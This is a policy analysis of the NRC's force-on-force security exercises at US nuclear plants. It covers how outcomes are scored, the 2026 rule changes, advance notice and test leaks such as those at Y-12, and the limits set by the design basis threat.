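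The second exercise takes the NRC a little under 600 hours a year across 18 plants, less than a third of a full-time job. The staff's estimate leaves out the extra guards and controllers that licensees have to provide.

The benefit of a second exercise depends on how many plants are weak. If 4 per cent are weak and each would fail 40 per cent of exercises, the second exercise would catch about one weak plant every six years that the first had missed, using some 3,500 inspector hours. If 20 per cent are weak, it would catch nearly one a year. In either case, finding a reactor site that would lose four attacks in ten seems worth the inspector hours, unless the same hours could find more weaknesses in another way.

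There is a serious argument for a single exercise. The staff say that inspectors find fewer weaknesses than they once did, so each additional exercise probably reveals less. Observing the licensee's own exercise also gives inspectors a second look on a different date, perhaps with different guards, which makes the two results more independent. Since one or two passes cannot establish much by statistics alone, time may be better spent choosing one demanding attack than staging another.

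The weakness in this argument is that the substitute, a licensee-run exercise, does not use the independent mock adversary force, the standard laser equipment or the NRC's own scenarios. If a weak plant would pass a licensee-run exercise 90 per cent of the time and an NRC exercise 60 per cent of the time, then passing one of each leaves a 12 per cent chance that the plant is weak, compared with 9 per cent after passing two NRC exercises. Inspectors are also about to spend less time choosing the attack, which weakens the case for relying on one well-chosen attack.

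Several industry representatives told the staff that one NRC exercise and one observed exercise were enough, and some comments described a return to two NRC exercises as a step backwards. Other representatives preferred to hold two exercises in a single visit because it would be more efficient.

In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated 2 April, the commissioners accepted most of the staff's recommendations but kept the single exercise. They also kept the inspection of a licensee-run exercise, and asked the staff to do this more efficiently by using fewer inspectors and more technology. They did not explain why they had rejected the case for two exercises.

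The memorandum also tells the agency to adjust its oversight promptly if it sees a significant decline in performance. One exercise per plant will make a decline harder to see. Suppose the true failure rate doubled from 3.5 to 7 per cent of exercises. With 54 exercises over a three-year round, the chance of seeing enough failures to stand out from ordinary variation at the usual 5 per cent level would be only about one in three. With 108 exercises, the chance would be about one in two.

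Outsiders may not be able to make even that comparison. The commissioners approved a change in how inspectors describe an exercise's outcome. The staff's proposal would remove the labels "effective" and "ineffective", so there would be no published failures to count.

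## What the scoring of an exercise records and leaves out

The NRC's ratings show whether the mock attackers "destroyed" all the targets they needed to, but not how close they came. Guards pass whether they stop an attack at the fence or at the last door. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to drop the ratings, and in June the agency proposed a rule that could change what counts as a successful attack.

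### The four outcomes

The NRC's report for 2025 uses four ratings:

- **Effective:** the licensee demonstrates that it can carry out its protective strategy effectively, in line with its approved security plans and the NRC's requirements.
- **Marginal:** the guards prevent the loss of the complete target set, but the attackers "destroy" part of it before the guards stop them.
- **Ineffective:** the licensee does not demonstrate that it can carry out its strategy effectively.
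- **Indeterminate:** an anomaly skews the result so much that inspectors cannot determine the outcome.

The definition of "ineffective" is little more than the reverse of "effective", so it doesn't specify what the attackers must do to win. The NRC staff's background paper of February 2026 is more specific. An exercise is ineffective if the attackers destroy or compromise every component of the target set selected for it, and effective if the licensee's strategy protects that set. The paper has no marginal rating.

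Suppose a target set has three components, any one of which could keep the fuel cool. The table applies both sets of definitions to six invented engagements.

| What happens | Rating in the report for 2025 | Rating in the staff paper |
|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the attackers at the outer fence | Effective | Effective |
| Guards stop the last attacker at the final door, after heavy losses | Effective | Effective |
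| Attackers destroy two components before the guards stop them | Marginal | Probably effective |
| Attackers destroy all three components | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| A controller wrongly rules several guards dead, and the attackers go on to win | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Guards win with a move that contradicts their training | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

The staff paper does not explicitly cover the loss of only part of a target set. "Effective" is the better fit, because the surviving component would still prevent damage to the fuel. Inspectors rated one exercise marginal in 2025. Under the staff paper's three ratings, they would probably have rated it effective, making 31 effective exercises that year instead of 30, and the public would not have known that the attackers had destroyed part of a target set.

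In the last row of the table, the guards win by improvising but the rating gives them no credit for it, because the exercise is meant to test the licensee's strategy and such a win does not show that the strategy works. Improvisation might still save the plant in a real attack.

### What happens when indeterminate exercises drop out

Leaving out indeterminate exercises can make the failure rate look better or worse. Without the eight indeterminate exercises from 2022 to 2025, the failure rate for those years is 3.7 per cent (five failures in 134 exercises).

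Leaving these eight exercises out overstates the failure rate by about 0.2 percentage points if the guards would have won all of them. If the attackers would have won even one, it understates the rate, possibly by more than five points.

In the first round of the current programme, from 2004 to 2007, the NRC attributed all five indeterminate results to poor exercise control or administrative halts. Either problem could occur whichever side was winning, and the published totals do not show which side was ahead. Controllers probably have more chances to make mistakes in a long, confused fight than in a quick one, so the exercises with indeterminate results may have been harder for the guards than average.

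### Passes that revealed a weakness

A pass can hide a lapse in how a plant looks after its equipment, as a case in the NRC's report for 2007 shows. The licensee had kept the keys to a security response vehicle in an unprotected place, and the mock attackers took them and used the vehicle in their attack. The guards still won and the plant passed. Its managers changed their procedures afterwards.

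This exercise counts the same in the totals as one in which the attackers never got past the fence. The NRC does not describe how close the attackers came to winning, so the guards may have won comfortably. But the attackers had found a way to use the guards' own equipment against them, and the score does not record that.

According to the same report, licensees often make changes after a win, even though no rule requires it. Some add fences or locks because the attackers were not delayed enough. Others put sensors, cameras or lighting further out to detect an attack sooner, or hire more guards to improve their chances of intercepting one. These changes don't always point to a serious weakness, since a cautious manager may add a fence just to be safe. The NRC did not publish how many wins led to such changes, but the number would be useful. If it was only ten among the 172 exercises of the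 first round, most wins were probably comfortable. If it was 100, guards probably often won in spite of gaps in the defence.

Guards can also win an exercise while shooting some of their own side, and the rating does not show how many guards "died" this way. The NRC staff wrote in 2026 that exercises had led them to advise licensees on how guards move and identify targets, to reduce the risk of friendly fire.

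Inspection findings cover some of what the scoring leaves out. In 2007, inspectors made five findings during force-on-force inspections. Three were unrelated to who won: a poorly assessed change to a security plan, a firearms course that lacked required elements, and a failure to meet the rules on vehicle barriers. But inspectors normally make a finding only when the licensee has fallen short of a requirement or a standard it set for itself. Leaving the keys unprotected broke no requirement, so this weakness could be missing from both the rating and the count of findings.

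### What a graded record would add

A fuller record of each exercise could include:

- how far the attackers got, and how much of the target set they destroyed;
- how long the guards took to detect the attack and recognise what it was;
- how much more time the attackers needed when the guards stopped them;
- how many guards and attackers "died", and how many guards died by friendly fire;
- when controllers had to intervene, and which side benefited.

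The time to spare would be particularly useful, because it can show how likely a plant is to lose even if it has never lost. Suppose two plants each win two exercises, so their pass/fail records are identical. Plant A's guards stop the attackers with four minutes to spare in one exercise and five in the other, while Plant B's guards have 10 seconds to spare in one and 20 in the other.

Suppose also that each plant's margin varies between exercises along a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes. If the average margin is m minutes, the chance of losing an exercise is Φ(−m/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Plant A, with an average margin of 4.5 minutes, would lose about 1 per cent of exercises, and Plant B, with an average of 15 seconds, would lose about 45 per cent.

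Luck can still strongly affect the average of two exercises, which has a standard error of 2/√2, or 1.4 minutes. The 95 per cent lower bound on Plant A's true average margin is therefore 4.5 − 1.645 × 1.41, or about 2.2 minutes. At that margin, the plant would lose 14 per cent of exercises. If we knew only that it had passed both exercises, and not by how much, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share it would lose would be 78 per cent.

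The two-minute spread is invented, but the NRC could estimate a real one from the hundreds of exercises it has held since 2004. The bell curve is a bigger assumption. If an alarm fails completely, for example, the guards may lose their whole margin at once, and a record of comfortable wins would not reveal that risk.

Other measures would need careful reading too. Some licensees may plan to fight close to the target, so attackers who get deep into the site do not necessarily reveal a weakness. A time-out called for safety can distort the timings, and guards might learn to improve the recorded numbers rather than the defence.

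Secrecy limits what the NRC could publish, because a list of plants with narrow margins would help a real attacker. But a yearly industry-wide summary would not have to identify any plant. The law already requires the agency to report to Congress in both classified and unclassified form, so the classified version could include the details of each site.

### How a failed exercise becomes a Green finding

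Until the 2026 changes, an ineffective exercise counted as a performance deficiency. The NRC uses this term when a licensee fails to meet a requirement, or a standard it has set for itself, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Inspectors then used the Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process to decide how serious the deficiency was.

The NRC grades a finding Green for very low security significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. It takes no further action on a Green finding once the licensee has corrected the fault. Any finding above Green brings additional oversight, and a plant with enough serious findings could be ordered to shut down.

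In both failures in the first round of the programme, in 2007, the armed guards failed to get between the attackers and the equipment they were protecting. Both findings were rated above Green, and the totals in the NRC's report for 2007 imply that they were White. A single White finding was then enough to move a plant out of the lowest band of oversight. Inspectors also watched further exercises at both sites to check that the corrections worked.

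By contrast, all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to Green findings. This doesn't necessarily mean that recent failures were less serious, because the NRC had also changed how it rated them. In 2007, the rating depended on which critical equipment the attackers had affected and whether their actions could have harmed public health and safety. In their 2026 proposal, NRC staff described a Green finding as the normal result of an ineffective exercise, so readers may not be able to tell from the colour how serious a failure was.

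The change must have come after the 2007 ratings, and probably before 2018. One clue is a 2013 note in the NRC's inspection manual, on inspecting target sets, which says that significance ratings no longer take account of "Part 100 releases". Part 100 is the section of the NRC's rules on where reactors may be built, and it covers the radiation doses that people nearby could receive in an accident. Once the agency stopped considering whether an attack would cause a release on that scale, it had one less reason to rate a failure above Green. But the note does not mention exercises, so it doesn't show when or why their ratings changed. The staff proposal lists "the treatment of violations associated with exercise outcomes" among the most significant changes since 2004, but gives no date or reason.

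In a failure rated as being of "very low security significance", the mock attackers had "destroyed" everything they needed to destroy to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. There is a reasonable case for the low rating, since nobody has attacked the plant, the simulation is imperfect, and the licensee has to correct the fault. But most people who read the rating would assume that the attackers had achieved little.

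### The decision to drop the ratings

The NRC staff proposed removing the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and no longer treating a lost exercise as a performance deficiency or a finding in itself. Inspectors could still make findings about other faults they saw. The licensee would still have to record and correct its weaknesses, and the NRC would check a sample of the corrections during routine inspections. The commissioners approved the change on 2 April 2026, describing the new approach to outcomes as "about learning and correcting any weaknesses".

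The new policy brings the agency's practice closer to the NRC's 2004 description of the exercises as something other than pass/fail inspections.

The staff argued mainly that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios. This is plausible, because a licensee that would receive a finding for losing has a reason to argue that a difficult attack is unrealistic. Without that penalty, it may accept a harder attack and learn more from it. Industry representatives similarly said that the change would put the emphasis on improving protective strategies. But the staff did not estimate how many disputes the ratings had caused or how much harder the scenarios might become without them.

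The staff also argued that time-outs and simulated actions can skew the guards' performance, so it is unfair to issue a violation for the result. This argument is less convincing, because inspectors could already rate a badly skewed exercise indeterminate. But a smaller distortion might decide a close fight without being serious enough for that rating.

Saving time was not much of a reason. The staff expected to save about two hours of paperwork for each ineffective exercise, and there has been only about one a year.

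The staff acknowledged one disadvantage was that people might see licensees as less accountable for correcting their faults. The lost penalty is small, since a Green finding already required little more than correcting the fault. But a violation did put the failure on the formal record. The NRC's public summaries show which plants have security findings, though not what was wrong.

The greater loss is a series of results comparable from year to year. The staff noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because inspectors would no longer formally decide outcomes. The law still requires the NRC to describe the results of each evaluation, but the provision quoted in its reports does not specify ratings. The agency could comply by describing lessons and corrections without disclosing how often the attackers won.

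The NRC's new inspection procedure, which took effect in July 2026, still requires inspectors to verify that the guards "can successfully protect against the design basis threat". They can hardly do this without noticing whether the attackers destroyed the target set.

The NRC could therefore publish the number of exercises in which the attackers destroyed a complete target set, without naming the plants or issuing findings for the losses. This would remove much of the incentive to fight over scenarios and preserve a measure that goes back to 2004. Some licensees might still care about the count, but an anonymous total would put less pressure on them than a finding against their own plant.

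The new procedure also includes an "exercise scoring methodology", which scores the complexity of the attack rather than the performance of the guards, so it is not a graded replacement for the old ratings. If the NRC published those scores alongside the number of exercises the attackers won, readers could better distinguish a stronger defence from an easier test.

### A proposed change in what counts as sabotage

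The guards must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. The security rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would instead require them to prevent a release of radioactive material that exceeds dose limits the agency already uses in licensing reactors. Under that rule, a core could melt without the guards having failed, provided the plant's other protections kept the release below the limits.

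The proposal also introduces "achievable target sets", which meet three conditions:

- attackers within the design basis threat could destroy or disable them;
- once the attackers were no longer able to interfere, the plant's staff could not repair or offset the damage in time to keep the release within the limits;
- their loss would lead irreversibly to a release above the limits.

Licensees would have to identify these sets by analysing their own sites. They could not assume that the guards would win, but they could count the delay the guards would cause. They could also count preventive action by the plant's operators, but only if the operators would have enough time, safe conditions, training, approved procedures and equipment already in place.

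The NRC's reason for the change is that a dose limit can apply to many kinds of reactor, including those without a conventional core. A dose limit also relates more directly to the harm people outside the plant would suffer. But it makes the result of an exercise depend more on calculation. Inspectors can see whether the attackers have "destroyed" a set of components, but not whether operators would restore cooling after a real battle, or how much radiation would escape if they failed.

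When the NRC unveiled the proposal, Lyman said in a statement that it was "the height of irresponsibility" to accept nuclear disasters worse than Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident in Pennsylvania that melted part of a reactor's core (Union of Concerned Scientists, *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, 2026). He later wrote that, under the new standard, the NRC would not count a meltdown as severe as Three Mile Island's as radiological sabotage, even if the guards had been unable to prevent it.

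This follows from the proposed wording if the release stays within the limits, but only for plants that adopt the new objective. According to the NRC, existing plants could comply without changing their security programmes, by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage. They could also switch to the new objective, which would probably cost less because they would guard fewer targets. The effect on existing plants therefore depends on how many switch, and on whether the NRC keeps this part of the proposal in its final rule.

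A switch could reduce the number of failures even if the guards did not improve. Suppose that attackers destroy a complete target set, as currently defined, in four exercises out of 100, and that the licensees estimate in their analyses that the release would stay within the limits in three of those cases. The same exercises would then count as one failure instead of four. To keep the figures comparable, the NRC would have to keep recording how often the attackers could have damaged the core or the spent fuel.

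## Advance notice and defenders who learn the test

Licensees know weeks ahead when a force-on-force exercise will take place. They can use that time to make the plant safer, or only to make it more likely to pass the exercise.

### Who knows what, and when

The NRC gives less notice than it used to. In the 1990s licensees could have up to 12 months, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) gives eight to 12 weeks for the redesigned programme, and Lochbaum put it at about six weeks in 2012. Under the 2025 procedure, notice could not fall below about three weeks, because everyone on site learns from the inspectors' planning week when the exercise week will be.

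The scenario of an exercise is kept more secret than its date. Holt and Andrews (2006) write in *Nuclear Power Plants*, a briefing for Congress, that the guards taking part do not know the scenario, but several other groups do.

| Who | What they know before the exercise | When they learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee's managers | The dates of the inspection | Weeks ahead |
| Mock adversary force | The scenarios | End of the planning week |
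| Licensee staff who prepare the exercise | The attackers' detailed plans, which they may challenge | Between the planning week and the exercise week |
| Controllers and observers | Details of the scenario, after signing a promise not to disclose them | Before the exercise |
| Guards taking part | The period of several hours in which the attack will come | Before the exercise |

Surprise therefore depends on the discretion of the guards' own colleagues. GAO staff watched three inspections at two sites for the 2006 audit and noticed lapses in two of them. During a safety check before one exercise, a site employee made gestures that may have shown guards which targets the mock attackers would go for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see mock attackers taking up position inside the protected area before the exercise began. GAO thought such lapses could help guards perform better,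 but did not establish that either lapse had changed a result. NRC officials said they had revised the procedure for safety checks and told inspectors to watch for signs that guards knew the scenario.

### Why the NRC gives notice, and what it costs

A surprise mock attack on a nuclear plant would be dangerous because guards on ordinary duty carry live ammunition and could shoot someone they took for a terrorist. In an October 2003 letter defending its record, the NRC gave the safety of participants as one reason for postponing exercises after the September 2001 attacks.

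NRC officials told GAO that they gave so much notice in the 1990s because licensees needed time to assemble a second guard force. The mock attackers, laser equipment, military advisers and controllers also have to be at the site in the same week.

Because guards know the exercise is coming, it cannot test how alert they are on an ordinary night. Alertness matters most at the start of an attack, when someone has to notice an alarm and decide that an animal or a faulty sensor did not cause it. Guards who expect an attack within hours are unlikely to dismiss an alarm or to be asleep. An NRC inspector found a guard at one plant sleeping for more than half an hour. GAO took this case from the inspection records for 2000 and 2001, but one case does not show how common the problem was.

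Suppose a plant stops 95 per cent of attacks when its guards are alert, but only 50 per cent when someone in a key post is drowsy or distracted, which is the case 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of stopping an attack at a random moment is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5 per cent. Announced exercises would measure the 95 per cent figure, however many the NRC held.

A failure is harder to excuse for the same reason. A plant that loses after weeks of warning would probably also lose without it.

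The NRC can still make the timing less predictable. In the exercises that GAO watched, the day and night attacks followed the same schedule each time, and the attackers usually attacked soon after the agreed period began. NRC officials replied that attackers sometimes wait longer to keep the guards uncertain. If the period lasted several days, guards would find it harder to stay on high alert, but the licensee would have to keep a second guard force and a full set of controllers ready the whole time.

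### Three kinds of preparation

| Preparation | Example | Does it outlast the exercise? | Would it help against real attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | A new fence | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary reinforcement | Extra guards for one week | No | Only in that week |
| Test-specific learning | Knowing that mock attacks tend to start early in the agreed period | Yes | No |

The same step can belong in different rows, depending on whether it outlasts the exercise. A licensee that hires ten guards beforehand improves its defence if it keeps them, but improves only its exercise result if it lets them go the following week.

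Notice of a test can lead to lasting improvement. At one site GAO visited, attackers reached their targets in two of three exercises, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The NRC decided to inspect the site again. The licensee told GAO that it spent $37 million on security in the six months before the second inspection. It raised guard posts to give a better view, demolished several buildings that attackers could have hidden behind, and added cameras. The guards then defended the site adequately. They knew the test was coming, but the raised posts and cameras would also have been there in a real attack.

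### Extra guards for the test

Temporary reinforcement was common in the 1990s. For the 2003 audit, GAO read the reports on all 80 OSRE evaluations the NRC made between 1991 and 2001. In at least 45 of them, the licensee gave its guards extra training for the test, or added guards, barriers or defensive positions that were not in its security plan. Licensees did not have to tell the NRC about these changes.

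Of the 45 plants that had prepared in these ways, 10 (22 per cent) lost at least one exercise, compared with 19 of the other 35 (54 per cent). Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap, but the gap does not measure the effect of extra guards. Well-run plants may have been more likely both to prepare and to win. Some of the 45 may have trained harder without adding guards, and some of the benefit of that training would have lasted.

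GAO may also have misclassified some plants. The reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told the auditors that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the security plan called for. The average excess at those plants was 80 per cent. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations used only the planned number, so at least seven of the 35 plants classed as having no extra guards must have had them.

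After the test, a licensee could remove the security measures it had added. The NRC could not object because it could enforce only the licensee's security plan, which did not include those measures.

The Department of Energy (DOE), which holds exercises at its own nuclear sites, had a different rule. It gave a site up to a year's notice and let it strengthen its defences, but whatever the site added became a lasting part of its security plan, and inspectors came back to check that it was still there.

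From November 2000, the NRC banned plants from adding guards, positions and barriers for its evaluations, but it held only eight more before suspending the programme. In the GAO testimony to Congress *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Wells (2004) said the agency would either continue the ban in the new programme or make licensees write any reinforcement into their plans.

To enforce such a ban, inspectors need to know what is normal at the site. The 12 draft security plans that GAO had read by then did not show where guards would be posted, and described defensive positions only as established "where necessary". Each site kept the details in its own procedures, and an inspector had to know those to spot an addition.

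If the ban worked, temporary reinforcement cannot explain why failures fell after the 1990s. Most plants had extra guards in the 1990s, yet plants failed far more often then than they did later without the extra guards.

The ban of 2000 did not cover training, and readiness could still rise before an exercise and fade afterwards. DOE officials told GAO that they preferred yearly exercises partly because sites had to keep up their standards when the next exercise was always a few months away. The NRC's exercises are three years apart, although licensees must also hold their own every year.

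### How guards could learn the test

A plant faces an exercise every three years under much the same rules. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff said in 2026 that the attackers come from one of two teams. With about 18 inspections a year, each team would attack about nine sites annually, so its habits could become familiar across the industry.

An individual guard would not learn much from the NRC's exercises alone. With two exercises every three years, a guard could take part in at most eight over 12 years, and probably fewer because the plant has several shifts. Most of the knowledge would build up among managers and trainers. A company with six sites would have about two inspections a year, and it could send observers to inspections elsewhere. Guards from many plants have also served in the mock adversary force. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set up a workshop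 for controllers to share lessons from past exercises. All of this is legitimate, and a regulator would want much of it to happen.

Defenders can learn the attackers' habits. Guards who know that the attack usually comes early can be most alert then. A licensee that challenges parts of a scenario also learns which attacks the inspectors are willing to defend as fair, and can use that knowledge in the next exercise three years later.

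Defenders can also learn the rules. The mock adversary force may not use more attackers than the design basis threat allows. In two exercises at the site that later spent $37 million, guards left their outdoor posts once they had accounted for that number of attackers, leaving nobody there to cover a gap the attackers had made in the perimeter. In a real attack, they could not have known that no one else was coming. Their habit may have come from training against the design basis threat rather than from earlier exercises, but it would be just as dangerous. The inspectors noticed it and decided that they could not validate the site's strategy from those exercises.

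Guards who had learned to shelter behind bushes would do better in an exercise than in a real fight, because a bush can block the laser beams used to simulate gunfire but not a bullet.

Other lessons from the same equipment would also help in a real attack, so they don't count as test-specific learning. In one inspection that GAO watched, the lasers showed that several guards were firing at attackers who were too far away to hit. The NRC advised the licensee to correct this in training, and guards who learned the lesson would waste less ammunition in a real attack. Learning to reach a post quickly, report clearly by radio or suspect a diversion would help too, as would familiarity with the mock attackers' tactics, to the extent that terrorists used similar ones.

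Plants may have become better at passing the old test before the NRC redesigned it. GAO's figures add up to 29 failures in 80 evaluations by 2001, compared with Lyman's 27 in 57 by 1998. If both counted failures the same way, only two of the last 23 evaluations were failures. Twelve of those 23 were second evaluations of the same plants. However, the two sources may define failure differently, and the failure rate would also have fallen if the plants' defences had really improved.

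### What learning does to the value of a pass

In the invented example, one plant in five is weak. If weak plants pass 60 per cent of exercises, a plant that has passed twice has a 9 per cent chance of being weak. If defenders at weak plants learned the test well enough to pass 90 per cent of the time, that chance would rise to 17 per cent. Getting it back to 9 per cent would take 11 passes in a row, or more than 16 years at two exercises every three years.

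The industry's failure rate would fall from 9.6 to 3.6 per cent of exercises, although no plant had become safer. The rate would fall by the same amount if licensees had made about four in five of the weak plants sound and nobody had learned anything about the test.

One way to tell whether guards have improved or only learned the test would be to change the exercise in a way they could not anticipate, such as by using attackers nobody in the industry had faced, and see whether the results got worse. But failures are too rare for this to work quickly. Even if unfamiliar attackers doubled the failure rate from 3.5 to 7 per cent, the NRC would need more than 600 exercises with each type of attacker to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It could probably detect the difference sooner by recording how narrowly the guards won.

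### The compromised tests at Y-12

DOE investigators documented a case in which guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, saw the test in advance. Y-12 makes and dismantles parts of nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. It is not a power plant, and DOE, rather than the NRC, is responsible for its security.

On 26 June 2003, Y-12's guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, and the site's manager became suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) established that two members of the guard force who were due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. When the investigators watched the simulations, they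 found that certain events would reveal which of the four attacks was under way. They concluded that no one should rely on the results.

The guards might have won even without seeing the test beforehand, since the simulations could have been wrong. But because they had seen it, the result can't show whether they would have.

The report's wider allegations rest on testimony alone. The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been passing on secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, a period in which several companies had held the guard contract. The details included which building and wall the attackers would choose, what their target was, and whether they would stage a diversion. Witnesses also described other ways of gaining an advantage:

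- managers replaced less prepared guards with their best ones;
- six or seven additional armed guards waited on standby to join in;
- guards parked trucks where they could use them as cover;
- guards removed the batteries from their laser equipment or covered its sensors, so that it would not register hits.

The investigators found no documents to support or refute these accounts, but judged them credible. A guard company official had already acknowledged to DOE that standby guards had taken part in past tests. Two employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. They said the company concentrated its training on the most vulnerable parts of the site, which the tests also focused on, so a guard who did not know this could mistake good training for a leak. Their explanation is plausible, because it is hard for an outsider to distinguish a guard force that has prepared for the likeliest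 attack from one that has been tipped off.

The company said it had since dealt with the standby guards by taking a "snapshot" of where guards were at a given time and starting the exercise with people in those places. Advance notice can hide both empty posts and inattentive guards, and a snapshot taken at a random moment would reveal only the empty posts.

Another test leaked at Y-12 in 2012, during an inspection DOE ordered after intruders broke into the site. DOE's inspector general reported on the leak in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012). According to a press account, *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government had emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid" even though its heading identified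 it as a test key. The employees said they had not meant to cheat. The investigators doubted this but could not disprove it, and noted that the email had not specifically told the recipient to keep the test secret.

These cases show that guards at a high-security site can get hold of a test beforehand, but not how often this happens at power plants. GAO did not suggest that the lapses it saw there were deliberate. Wells raised the 2003 case in Congress because the industry had also chosen the company involved to supply the mock attackers for the NRC's exercises.

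### The NRC's replies and later safeguards

The NRC objected strongly to the 2003 audit. In a letter that August, it called the draft "of a historical nature" and said it overlooked a new programme of more frequent and more realistic exercises. GAO answered that the NRC had not yet set up such a programme and was only running pilot exercises. In its October letter, the NRC accused GAO of drawing broad conclusions from "relatively minor, isolated problems".

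The complaint that the audit criticised past practice had some merit, because the NRC had banned temporary reinforcement almost three years earlier. The NRC also later adopted the three-year cycle and laser equipment that GAO had recommended. But the audit was meant to examine how the NRC had tested plants until 2001, and its figures on extra guards still matter for interpreting the 1990s results. In 2006, GAO recommended making the exercises less artificial, and the NRC neither agreed nor disagreed.

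Several of the NRC's current safeguards would make the abuses alleged at Y-12 harder to repeat. The agency supplies the laser equipment, and inspectors can rate a win indeterminate instead of a pass if the defenders used a special plan devised for the test. But leaks are harder to prevent as long as the licensee's staff handle the attack plans.

After the 2003 test, the Inspector General recommended that DOE consider whether the same contractor should both plan the tests and defend the site, and called for stronger barriers to keep information from the defenders. The NRC is moving towards combining these roles by letting licensees draft the scenarios and later run the exercises. A licensee could keep its scenario writers apart from its guards and their trainers, but the NRC would have to check that it did.

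The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute also asked for more consistency in September 2025, proposing a "structured and repeatable framework" for writing scenarios. This would make exercises fairer and easier to compare, but also easier to predict. DOE's assessors already choose from a catalogue of approved scenarios developed by a team at each site. Guards who have practised everything in a broad enough catalogue will also be ready for most real attacks, but if the catalogue is short, they can prepare just for the scenarios they might be tested on.

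## Limits on the mock attackers and who supplies them

The mock attackers may use only what the design basis threat allows, and organisations run by the nuclear industry manage them. A pass therefore shows that the guards beat a limited opponent, supplied by an industry with an interest in the guards winning. In 2026 the NRC tightened the limits on the attackers and decided to let licensees run the exercises after 2028.

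### The design basis threat as a ceiling

A licensee has no duty to defeat an attacker stronger than the design basis threat. The NRC sets that threat at the largest one that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, which excludes attacks by aircraft and by enemy states.

The case for limiting the mock attackers' capabilities is that the state handles threats beyond the limit. A power company cannot run spy networks or shoot down airliners, and it would make little sense for every plant to try. Governments can spread the cost of intelligence, airport security and air defence over thousands of possible targets. The NRC left aircraft out of its 2007 rule on the design basis threat. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC argued that active defence against them was a job for other federal bodies, including the military. A limit also tells licensees what kind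 of attack to prepare for and gives inspectors a clear standard to test against.

Lyman, a critic of the limits on mock attackers, acknowledges that "there are no practical protective measures" against an attack with a hijacked jet. But he objects that the NRC never required plants to defend themselves against drones, which are much smaller and slower.

The argument holds only if the state covers what the licensees do not. Soon after the September 11 attacks, the campaigners Paul Leventhal and Dan Hirsch wrote to the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, urging him to ask the Pentagon for anti-aircraft weapons at nuclear plants and to have National Guard troops reinforce the plants' guards. According to Lyman, Meserve replied only that the agency had taken some action and was evaluating its requirements. Force-on-force exercises do not test whatever protection the state now provides against aircraft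 and foreign armies.

### How the ceiling has moved

In April 2003 the NRC raised the limit on the threat that guards had to be able to defeat, partly by increasing the number of attackers. In a March 2007 rule, it wrote the tougher threat into its regulations and extended it in places. According to the Congressional Research Service, licensees had to assume that attackers could work in several teams, would know which equipment to target, and would be willing to die. In 2009 the NRC rejected a further increase.

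The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increases were or how the ceiling compares with what terrorists could do today. In its proposed security rule of June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the design basis threat as focused on "threats posed by non-state actors". Such groups can now buy equipment that few of them had in 2007. Lyman mentions drones with advanced military capabilities and cyberattacks that use artificial intelligence. If the ceiling stays the same while attackers gain new capabilities, it will cover a smaller share of possible attacks.

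### Whether cost set the ceiling

Lyman writes that the industry objected to the cost of stronger requirements and "fought the NRC all the way". GAO's 2006 audit gives more direct evidence because the auditors examined how the NRC arrived at the 2003 threat.

The NRC's threat analysts based their recommendations on intelligence about what terrorists had shown they could do, then asked the industry and others for comments. The industry objected to some of the proposals, including certain weapons, and the staff later changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials told GAO that the changes followed further analysis of the intelligence. GAO thought the timing made it look as though the staff had been guided by what the industry considered feasible to defend against. It did not establish that this was the reason, and it found the process generally logical.

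GAO also recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. Without them, a commissioner could reject a weapon because terrorists are unlikely to have it, because only an army could stop it, or because stopping it would be expensive, and give the same explanation each time.

The NRC has to consider cost at some point, since a company could always hire more guards. But how strong attackers might be is a separate question from how much of that threat a licensee should pay to defeat. If the NRC answers the two questions separately, the difference shows how much of the threat the government has to cover. If concern about cost lowers the threat estimate, the record won't show that difference, and no other agency will have a reason to cover it.

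The NRC openly intends the rule it proposed in June 2026 to save money. It estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future costs, with nearly all of the savings going to the industry. The rule covers much more than guards, including drug testing and the handling of sensitive information. In the June statement from the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman called saving money for reactor owners the rule's "clear objective". The NRC says the rule would remove unnecessary burdens while keeping reasonable assurance of security.

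### What exercises below the ceiling can measure

Suppose that real attacks fall into n types. Let w₁ be the chance that an attack, if one comes, is of type 1, and let s₁ be the chance that the guards would stop it, and so on for the other types. The plant's chance of stopping a real attack is then:

P(stop) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The w's add up to 1. Exercises help estimate s only for types of attack below the ceiling, and they provide no evidence about the w's.

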